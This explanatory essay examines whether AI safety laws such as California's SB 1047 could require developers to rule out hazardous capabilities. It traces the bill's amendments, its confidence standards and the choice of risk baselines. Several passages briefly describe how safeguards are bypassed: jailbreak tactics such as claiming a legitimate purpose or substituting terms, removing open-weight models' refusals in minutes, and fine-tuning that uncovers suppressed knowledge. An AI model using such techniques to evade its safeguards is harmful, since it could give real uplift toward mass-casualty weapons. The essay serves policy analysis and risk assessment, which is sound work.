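# Can AI safety rules require zero possibility of hazardous capabilities?

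## What a pre-deployment safety rule contains, and three meanings of "zero possibility"

A pre-deployment safety rule requires an AI developer to meet certain requirements before other people can use its model. Some rules ask only for tests, plans or published reports. Others, as drafted or as critics have read them, ask the developer to show that the model cannot help anyone kill large numbers of people or do comparable damage. The best-known example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the state's governor vetoed. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had such an ability. Whether any developer could meet such a requirement depends partly on the science of testing and partly on what "possibility" means.

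### Frontier models and covered models

The models at issue are general-purpose programs that can draft text, write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data, adjusting their internal numbers (called parameters, or weights) to improve their outputs, rather than coding each skill by hand. As a result, even developers often find it hard to predict which capabilities a model will acquire, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

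A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers who want to single out these models need a test that works before anyone has studied what a particular model can do, so they usually count the arithmetic operations used to train it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes this count as a way to pre-select possibly dangerous models for closer scrutiny. A model that meets a law's definition is called a covered model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Above that, a provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess its risks and report incidents, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, sets a threshold ten times higher and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million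 in yearly revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Such a threshold exempts smaller training runs, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects it to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems.

Operations are easy to count, but the count is only loosely related to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy", since it stands in for capability, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for risk. By the end of 2026, some frontier models probably fell below the line that legislators had drawn to cover them. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations and often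 considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov notes in the same thread that the statement leaves open whether the largest Claude models used more. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in its total, as FPF's *California's SB 53* points out, and Anthropic's figure reportedly does too, so differences in counting do not seem to explain the low figure. The early text of SB 1047 would also have covered models below the line that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks.

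### From training to release

Developers first collect and filter data. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage can add both skill and restraint. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

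The developer then builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts a chat window, web access and content filters around one or more models, such as GPT-5. The developer can let customers use the system over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Both count as deployment under SB 53, which defines "deploy" to cover making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The definition excludes a company's internal use, but the law attaches separate reporting duties to it.

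Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, take place during training, before release and sometimes afterwards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions under which they would hold back a release. Seven committed to elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Without elicitation, an evaluation can underestimate what a model can do.

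A model may change after it passes these tests. Developers update it, and outsiders attach new software to it or train it further. Any such change to what a model can do is a post-training modification, and a rule has to specify whether the developer must account for it in advance.

### Capability, tendency and harm

A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen has a hazardous capability. Whether it gives the explanation when asked depends on its tendencies, which researchers call propensity. Whether anyone dies depends on many other things as well. Bengio and colleagues draw these distinctions when they discuss how people might lose control of an AI system. The system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The same distinctions apply to misuse, except that the harmful intention belongs to the user and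 the relevant propensity is the model's readiness to comply.

You can't infer one of these quantities from another. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats risk as the result of capability and propensity together. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' unsafe choices in simulated tasks with a public ranking of general ability, and found capability and propensity "largely decoupled". Claude 4 Sonnet, which ranked high for ability, made unsafe choices much less often than most of the models ranked above it. A rule against hazardous capabilities would apply even to a powerful model with an excellent record of behaviour, because someone could still exploit its abilities.

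There can also be many steps between capability and harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A novice using that model would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, which some experts consider serious obstacles. Legislators who want to act before the harm occurs therefore tend to target a point between the two. Here, a hazardous capability is a model's ability that would make a specified grave harm, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon, much easier to cause.

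Two models may fail to answer a question about weapons for different reasons. One never learned the material, perhaps because its developer removed pathogen data before training. The other learned it but was later trained to refuse, or a filter blocks its answer. Refusals and filters are safeguards, as are limits on access and security for the model's files, and they all leave the capability in place. An ordinary user could not tell the two models apart, but a determined one might by using a jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose, substituting other terms, or asking about lesser-known chemical weapons. With an open-weight model, the user can also train the refusals away.

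*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of the answers it gives. Knowledge alone overstates the risk because the model may refuse to answer, while refusal rates alone can understate it because a model that refuses most requests may give usable instructions in the few cases where it complies. The scores use different units and none determines the others, so adding them up would be meaningless. A legislator who writes that an AI "cannot" do something therefore needs to specify whether the rule covers the model or the whole system. A company may be able to say that its system, with every safeguard running, does not give out weapons instructions, but be unable to say that its model lacks the knowledge.

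### The five parts of a rule

Anyone who drafts a rule of this kind settles five matters, either expressly or by leaving them to a regulator or a court.

1. Which models the rule covers. Training compute, revenue and benchmark performance are the candidates met so far.
2. What must be absent. It could be a piece of knowledge, a capability, a capability that survives the safeguards, or a level of risk above a stated limit, which is called a risk threshold. Ordinary language is seldom precise enough here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon and notes that someone must still decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.
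3. How certain the developer must be. This is the confidence standard, and it may be as strict as proof or as familiar as reasonable care. It comes with a burden of proof: either the developer must show that the capability is absent, or the regulator must show that it is present.
4. What evidence counts. A developer might offer examination-style questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, or an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. It matters a great deal whether the testers worked on the model with its safeguards on or off. Developers also leave a margin, as the Google DeepMind paper explains, because they cannot test continuously: the tests should raise an alarm some months, or some amount of computing, before a model reaches the threshold.
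5. What follows if the evidence falls short. The developer might have to withhold the model, release it with stronger safeguards, or merely publish what it found. SB 53 is close to the last of these. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and does not fix a standard that the model must meet.

These choices interact, so the severity of a rule depends on more than its confidence standard. A very strict standard that only requires developers who fall short to add safeguards can do less damage to their business than a much looser one that makes them shelve the model. The strict standard then serves mainly to separate models that need safeguards from those that don't. SB 1047 in its early form leaned towards this approach. A developer that could not exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability could still release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable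 risk remained. The definition of a hazardous capability also affects how hard the standard is to meet. A developer can be more confident that a model lacks one narrowly described skill than that it lacks every skill "comparable" to a list of disasters.

### Three readings of "zero possibility"

Let C be all the conditions in which somebody might use a model: every prompt, tool, jailbreak and post-training modification. Testers can try only a small part of C, called T. "Zero possibility" could mean any of the following.

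- Impossibility: under no condition in C would the model provide the hazardous help.
- Clean tests: under no condition in T did the model provide it.
- Negligible chance: given everything known, the probability that some condition in C would bring out the help is so low that a reasonable person may disregard it.

If a model cannot possibly give the help, accurate tests of it will come back clean. But clean tests don't show that the help is impossible, because a model that can give it may also pass if the testers don't try hard enough. To conclude from clean tests that the chance is negligible, somebody has to judge how hard the testers tried and consider other evidence, such as what the training data contained and how similar models have performed. They also have to decide how small a chance is small enough, and that threshold will be lower for a pandemic than for a burglary. Developers who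 talk of "ruling out" a capability generally need this kind of judgement, because ruling out means showing, to a stated degree of confidence, that the model lacks it.

Requiring impossibility raises the problem of how much to include in C. If C includes unlimited further training by experts with the right data, almost any large model could be taught the missing skill, and the rule would block models that are harmless as they stand. The drafter therefore has to limit C, but any limit leaves some possibility that the model could acquire or show the capability under conditions outside it.

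Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The testers cannot ask volunteers to make one, and even studying the real steps could breach national security law or a weapons treaty. Researchers therefore often rely on what Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Suppose a hundred people with no laboratory training attempt the proxy task. Half have the model, with its refusals switched off, and half have only the internet. The two groups do equally badly. A team of biologists then spends a month trying to extract dangerous instructions from the model and gets nothing beyond what a textbook contains.

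The tests found nothing worrying, and a reasonable person could treat the remaining chance of a hazardous capability as negligible, especially if the developer had filtered the training data and earlier models of similar strength had also shown nothing worrying. But these results do not prove that a hazardous capability is impossible, and neither would more results of the same kind. The fifty people given the model are only a sample of its possible users, the proxy task may differ from the real one in the very step where the model would have helped, and nobody has tested the software that somebody will attach to the model next year. These gaps are not evidence that the model is dangerous, but the developer still fails under the impossibility reading because it must prove impossibility and cannot do so with these results.

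Something close to this happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would find it. The company released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Neither company concluded that the capability was absent. A rule requiring proof of impossibility before release would have blocked both models on that evidence.

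## California's SB 1047: from "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable care"

Critics of SB 1047 said it would require developers to guarantee that nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the bill had never required certainty. The two sides were often arguing about different versions of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and legislators amended it at least eight times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators had removed the phrase that started the argument, "exclude the possibility", almost four months before the veto.

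### A way out of the bill's duties

Wiener's first draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), dated 7 February, centred on the "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. The listed harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks costing at least $500 million.

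Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make this determination, and either answer was lawful. A developer that answered yes filed a certificate with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that answered no could still train the model, but it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy in its possession, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol that specified its tests in advance. After training, it ran those tests and could make the determination then. If it still couldn't, it could release the model if it used reasonable safeguards and reported to the state every year on the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have.

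A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the draft offered a shortcut for the decision before training. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either a model that already had a determination or a model below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities. A company planning a somewhat weaker model than one another company had thoroughly tested could therefore rely on that company's determination and do no dangerous-capability testing of its own. By 8 April the California Legislature's amended text also required that the new model not have greater general capability, which addressed models that do badly on standard benchmarks but are more capable in other respects. The shortcut reduced the testing required of companies behind the frontier and left the difficult judgement to the few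 companies at the frontier. A mistake in one company's determination would also carry over to every developer that relied on it.

The developer had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury and state the basis for its conclusion. The February draft had no special protection for honest mistakes, but it treated a determination as unreasonable only if it was wrong because the developer had failed to take account of reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in the tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised safety body, had identified it by the time of release. A developer that relied on an unreasonable determination still owed all the duties it had tried to avoid.

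The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, in place by 20 March, added protection for good-faith errors. A developer that had wrongly exempted its model remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties. The time limit made this protection narrow. If a flaw came to light a year after training, the developer would have had to argue that its original determination had been reasonable.

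### The bar on unreasonable risk

Separate clauses prohibited training or releasing some models. The developer of a model without a positive safety determination had to "refrain" from starting training if there remained "an unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed disasters. A similar clause covered release but mentioned only use by a person.

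These clauses addressed the remaining risk of harm, whereas the exemption depended on what the model could do. A developer could therefore release a model that was clearly able to help with weapons, if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. A developer who excluded the possibility of a hazardous capability got lighter treatment, but the bill never required this for release.

For open-weight models, the distinction probably mattered less. If such a model had a hazardous capability, its developer would have struggled to argue that safeguards kept the risk reasonable, since users can remove them. This made the exemption almost the only dependable way to publish a covered model's weights, so its wording mattered a great deal to companies that wanted to publish them.

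### From an exemption to a duty for everyone

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the February scheme trapped developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they would have to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made a determination that depended on the tests. The Senate Judiciary Committee correctly replied, in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, that the bill as then written only required developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and that neither training nor release depended on it. The committee expected that most developers could not make the finding before training.

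An amendment of 16 April to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) turned the determination into a "limited duty exemption", and said that a developer "may" rather than "shall" consider before training whether its model qualified. The test stayed the same, including the words "reasonably exclude the possibility". The amendment also extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate that developers without an exemption had to file. A developer that ignored the exemption would therefore still have made a sworn statement, but about matters it could know: the results of its tests, the hazardous capabilities its model had or might have, and its own assessment of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.

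The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 5 June the Assembly amended the exemption so that developers no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. Under the California Legislature's June text, a developer qualified if it could "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A new definition specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The February draft had already required the safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance, so the amendment brought the exemption into line with the protocol.

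Two weeks later the exemption had been removed, for reasons given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument with approval. It also thought the exemption contradicted the rest of the bill, because if models above a certain size are inherently risky, it makes little sense to release some of them from every requirement.

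The amended bill imposed its duties on every developer of a covered model. Each had to adopt a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Developers now had to give assurance about a model's risk rather than its capabilities. They still had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing such a harm, but if it was, they could show that their safeguards were good enough.

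The committee also tightened the restriction on release. Based on Merriam-Webster's definition of "refrain", it worried that the word only required developers to try their best not to release a dangerous model. Its version prohibited them from using a model commercially or making it available while an unreasonable risk remained. The committee's summary of that version does not mention a ban on training.

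Industry's complaint had helped remove a provision that would have exempted many companies from the bill. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thought the bill reasonable on the whole, regretted the change because he thought it probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but only as part of complying with the full set of duties. Companies behind the frontier would lose most, because they could no longer claim an exemption before training by pointing to a stronger model.

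Greenblatt's argument is persuasive if the comparison with a stronger model is reliable. A company that trains a weaker version of a harmless model adds little danger, and a protocol for it is mostly paperwork. The committee's approach gives some protection against a mistake about the stronger model, because the second company would have to do its own assessment. But the committee offered no evidence that such mistakes were likely, and the catch-22 was a poor reason for abolishing the exemption. At most, it justified making the decision after training, which the bill already allowed.

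### Assurance, care and unreasonable risk

"Reasonable assurance" comes from auditing, where it means a high but not absolute degree of confidence that a company's accounts contain no important misstatement. SB 1047 adopted the phrase without auditors' detailed standards for reaching that confidence. The June definition ruled out requiring certainty or practical certainty, but it set no minimum level of confidence. A regulator or a court would have had to decide how much was enough.

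"Reasonable care" is a much older standard, and it describes conduct. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a legal dictionary that defines it as the caution that "an ordinarily prudent and rational person would use in the circumstances". Someone who fails to take it is negligent. California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so the standard would have applied to AI developers without any new law. Under strict liability, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has advocated for some AI harms, a developer would pay for the damage however careful it had been.

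*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says that reasonable assurance was likely a higher standard than reasonable care. The two standards also measure different things. A developer that hires good testers, gives them enough time and follows the best methods available may still be unsure what its model can do. Such a developer has tested with reasonable care, but it lacks the evidence to give reasonable assurance, and more diligence won't help until the methods improve.

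The February and June texts left "unreasonable risk" undefined, so a court would probably have turned to the law of negligence. There, a risk is unreasonable if a prudent person would not run it, considering how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to avoid. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution when

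B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a cyberattack costing $500 million, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent it. P × L is $5,000, so on these figures alone the developer may leave out the safeguard. If the loss were a $10 trillion pandemic, P × L would be $100 million and the developer would have to pay for the safeguard. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, and nobody has a reliable value of P for a new frontier model. But the formula shows that a nonzero risk can be lawful, and that the tolerable probability falls as the possible loss grows.

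### The August amendments and the veto

In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee made the last large set of changes, many along the lines Anthropic had suggested. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A court would consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. According to Mowshowitz, the new wording also let developers train and evaluate a model without triggering the duties that applied before release, which removed what was left of the catch-22.

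California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government also replaced the penalty of perjury. Fines now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings says the attorney general could not sue at all until critical harm had happened or was imminent. The text Mowshowitz quotes supports a narrower reading, since it lists injunctions separately from fines and does not attach the same condition to them. A court could perhaps have stopped a careless release in advance, even though it could not have fined the developer for it.

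Brookings concludes that the change from requiring assurance to requiring care likely meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems fair, but the bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not comply merely by working carefully and then releasing a model it knew to be too dangerous.

Both houses passed this version, but Newsom (2024) vetoed it for other reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.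 He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified. He did not say that the bill demanded an impossible guarantee, so the veto is little evidence of whether a developer could have met any of the bill's confidence standards. California's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure.

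### Did the bill demand a guarantee?

In an April 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, the policy researcher Dean Ball wrote that the bill would make developers "guarantee", under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He thought this very hard to do for a general-purpose tool, partly because it was unclear what counted as using a hazardous capability. For example, he thought the bill might well apply if an attacker had GPT-4 write a phishing email to a wastewater plant. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

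Other critics focused on timing and punishment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (29 May 2024) argues that developers cannot always know a model's capabilities before training it, and that a state should not require certification until a model is about to be deployed. The trade group Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objects that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of every application built on their models. It calls this "an impossible task" and warns that failure could lead to a perjury charge, which carries up to four years in prison. In a letter quoted by Brookings, researchers at Caltech called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible".

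Brookings agrees with the Caltech researchers that nobody could prove every possible use of a frontier model safe, because it is so hard to elicit everything such a model can do, but replies that the bill did not require this. When the letter came out, the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly stated that this did not mean certainty. An honest mistake would not have been perjury either, since a conviction in California requires that the person knew the statement was false. Mowshowitz makes the same case about the August version, writing that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent all harm.

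Which side was right depends on the date.

| Version | What the developer had to show | Did every covered developer have to show it? | Penalty of perjury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | It could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | No, only to escape other duties | Yes, for the exemption certificate |
| 16 April | The same | No, and it need not consider the question | Yes, for the annual certificate as well |
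| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent | No | Yes |
| 20 June | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes |
| August | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

Ball was wrong about the structure of the April text. A developer that couldn't guarantee anything could still have trained its model and released it with safeguards. Chamber of Progress made the same mistake about the June text when it wrote that anyone developing a covered model "must affirm" that it had no hazardous capability. It also quoted the bill's words about what the model must not have but left out "reasonable assurance" in front of them. The Foundation for American Innovation was right that the first decision came before training, but the bill also provided for a test-based decision after training, which was close to what the foundation wanted.

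The critics had a better case than Brookings allows that the exemption was hard to earn. The bill did not state until June that certainty was unnecessary, so the reply to Ball has to rest on the word "reasonably", the provisions on foreseeable risks and, from March, the protection for good-faith errors. These suggest that a court would have accepted a careful judgement that the chance was negligible. But the developer also had to allow for post-training modifications, which the bill defined as changes to a model's capabilities "by any means", including additional training. As Brookings acknowledges, even the version of 16 May let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. With no limit on retraining, a developer that read the text literally could hardly have excluded the possibility by testing.

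Under the June text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing power originally used to train it no longer counted as a version of the first developer's model. The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that even a limit of this sort was workable. Its own version set the limit at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the smallest training run that the bill covered. The committee wrote of a developer "guaranteeing" its model's safety against any fine-tuning below that limit, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." It compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested training on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the original amount. A change in behaviour is not the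 same as a new hazardous capability, but the comparison shows how much fine-tuning the developer would have had to answer for.

The perjury objection was weaker. An engineer who sincerely believed a certificate that turned out to be wrong would not have committed perjury. Still, a company's lawyers may hesitate to let an executive swear to a prediction about an untrained model, even when a conviction is very unlikely. Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision. Such worries would have discouraged some developers from claiming exemptions they deserved, although they could always have accepted the ordinary duties.

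After 20 June, every covered developer had to provide reasonable assurance, so the critics could fairly call it compulsory. But the assurance concerned unreasonable risk, and a developer could provide it by relying on safeguards. Mowshowitz's reply that the bill required prudent conduct and no proof of any kind was correct by August.

The remaining disagreement was about models that no prudent developer could make safe enough to release. Open-weight models could have been particularly affected, since Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading ones of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might keep such a model, or its weights, off the market. He argued that if a company could not release a model without negligently risking a catastrophe, it should fix the problem or find another business model. The Foundation for American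 Innovation, by contrast, held that if a hacker fine-tunes an open model to write malicious code, the hacker is to blame for the damage, not the developer.

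## Defining the capability that must be absent

Before a developer can show that its model lacks a hazardous capability, someone has to define the term. Under the 5 June 2024 text of California's SB 1047, a covered model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable certain grave harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This definition determined what the developer had to look for, regardless of how confident it had to be that the capability was absent.

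### The listed harms

The June text named three harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that, acting autonomously, hurts people or steals or damages property in a way that would be criminal for a human

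The definition's high thresholds excluded most misuse. Helping a fraudster steal $1 million, for example, would not count as a hazardous capability. But the definition also included other grave threats "of comparable severity", so a developer had to consider disasters it didn't list. The text didn't define mass casualties either, so a developer could not tell whether an attack that killed twenty people would qualify.

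The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, considered the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in testing, according to the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee. It wanted to drop the figure and to count property damage from weapons as well as deaths. The institute was right about testing, because testers can measure whether a model can break into a replica of a water utility's computers but not the cost of a real attack, which depends on how many utilities run the same software and how quickly they restore service. A cautious developer would probably treat any strong ability to attack infrastructure as hazardous, so the figure narrows the definition less than it appears to.

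The bill's figure is low compared with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A $10 billion cyberattack would be twenty times the bill's figure but still fall short of OpenAI's, although OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

In August the California Legislature limited the cyberattack clause to models that carry out an attack or give "precise instructions" for one. This probably excludes Dean Ball's example of a phishing email to a wastewater plant, since writing a persuasive email does neither.

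### Harm that would otherwise be harder to cause

The words "significantly more difficult" narrow the definition most, because they exclude harm that people could cause almost as easily by other means. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Senator Wiener explained that he was concerned with a model that could design a novel biological weapon and plan its use, not one that tells someone how to make a bomb, which a search engine can already do. Researchers call the danger that a model adds, compared with some baseline, its marginal risk.

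The California Assembly's privacy committee thought the clause excluded too much. For example, the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the clause with a narrower exclusion, for harm that results from information the public can get elsewhere. It admitted that this was "imperfect", because AI developers would in effect get some of the protection from lawsuits that federal law gives to websites, and because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The August text addressed the second problem by limiting the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in a source other than a covered model.

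The exclusion for public information is easier to apply to a single fact than to a long piece of assistance. A model might make an attack much easier by gathering a hundred published facts, putting them in order and working out why an experiment failed. The June wording would have covered this model. Under the August wording, a court could have excluded the model's help because every fact was public, or counted it because the finished plan was not. The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not cover a model that carries out an attack itself.

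### Expert modification and the safety margin

Under the June text, a model had a hazardous capability even if the ability stayed hidden until outside experts, "intending to demonstrate those abilities", had fine-tuned it or added tools. This widens the definition considerably, but with good reason, because training a model to refuse can hide its knowledge. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives a political example. The Chinese model Qwen 2 repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version contradicted that position.

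The fine-tuned model was probably drawing mostly on facts that Qwen 2 had already learned. The example therefore shows that cheap fine-tuning can uncover knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether such fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it never had. The bill's clause covered both cases. Apart from the 25% ceiling on fine-tuning, it did not limit what the experts could add. If they give a model the missing material and it then helps with a weapon, they may have shown only that the material is dangerous. The same doubt arises when researchers retrain a model after its developer has removed dangerous knowledge from it.

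NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, thought it impractical to expect developers to certify a model as free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections" they had added, but such removal is the realistic case for an open-weight model. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, the experts' results overstate what a customer could do, though they matter if somebody steals the weights.

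The margin for models that "come close" to a hazardous capability was in the exemption rather than the definition, and it further widened what a developer had to rule out. A model that could cause $400 million of damage would not have met the definition, but it presumably would have come close. The text did not specify how large a "reasonable margin for safety" should be, and developers had to explain in their protocols how their tests allowed for one. Read literally, the text also counted later improvements twice, since both the definition and the exemption allowed for them. By August the legislature had dropped the margin, the clause on experts and the term "hazardous capability", but developers still had to describe how they tested for the risks of later modification.

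### Three baselines, one model

How much easier a model makes a task depends on what its user would have without it. Suppose a regulator counts a model as making a harm significantly easier if it at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. A developer tests a new model with its refusals switched off, and 30% of the volunteers succeed. The developer then gives the same task to three comparison groups: one with only the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots; one with today's public internet, which includes guides that people wrote with AI; and one with the best model already released.

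| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Ratio | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 30% | 6.0 | Yes |
| Today's public internet | 16% | 30% | 1.9 | No, but only just |
| Best released model | 28% | 30% | 1.1 | No |

Every row describes the same new model. Suppose ten successors follow, each raising the volunteers' success rate by two percentage points over the last. If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, all ten pass easily. But half of the volunteers succeed with the tenth, which is ten times the rate without AI.

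Companies and governments use all of these baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends concentrating on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. Uplift studies usually use the same baseline, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. Meta, for example, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a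 competitor released a similarly dangerous model with less protection.

The argument for comparing a model with those already released is that withholding it does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models: one that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk and needs lighter checks than one that exceeds the most capable closed models. It also finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed historical baseline is consistent but could hold back development, depending on what others do.

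The main danger, as in the example of the ten successors, is that each model may look safe beside its predecessors while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have no shared baseline, which makes such a rise harder to detect. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model joins those already in use. People may then be able to combine two models to do harm that neither could do alone.

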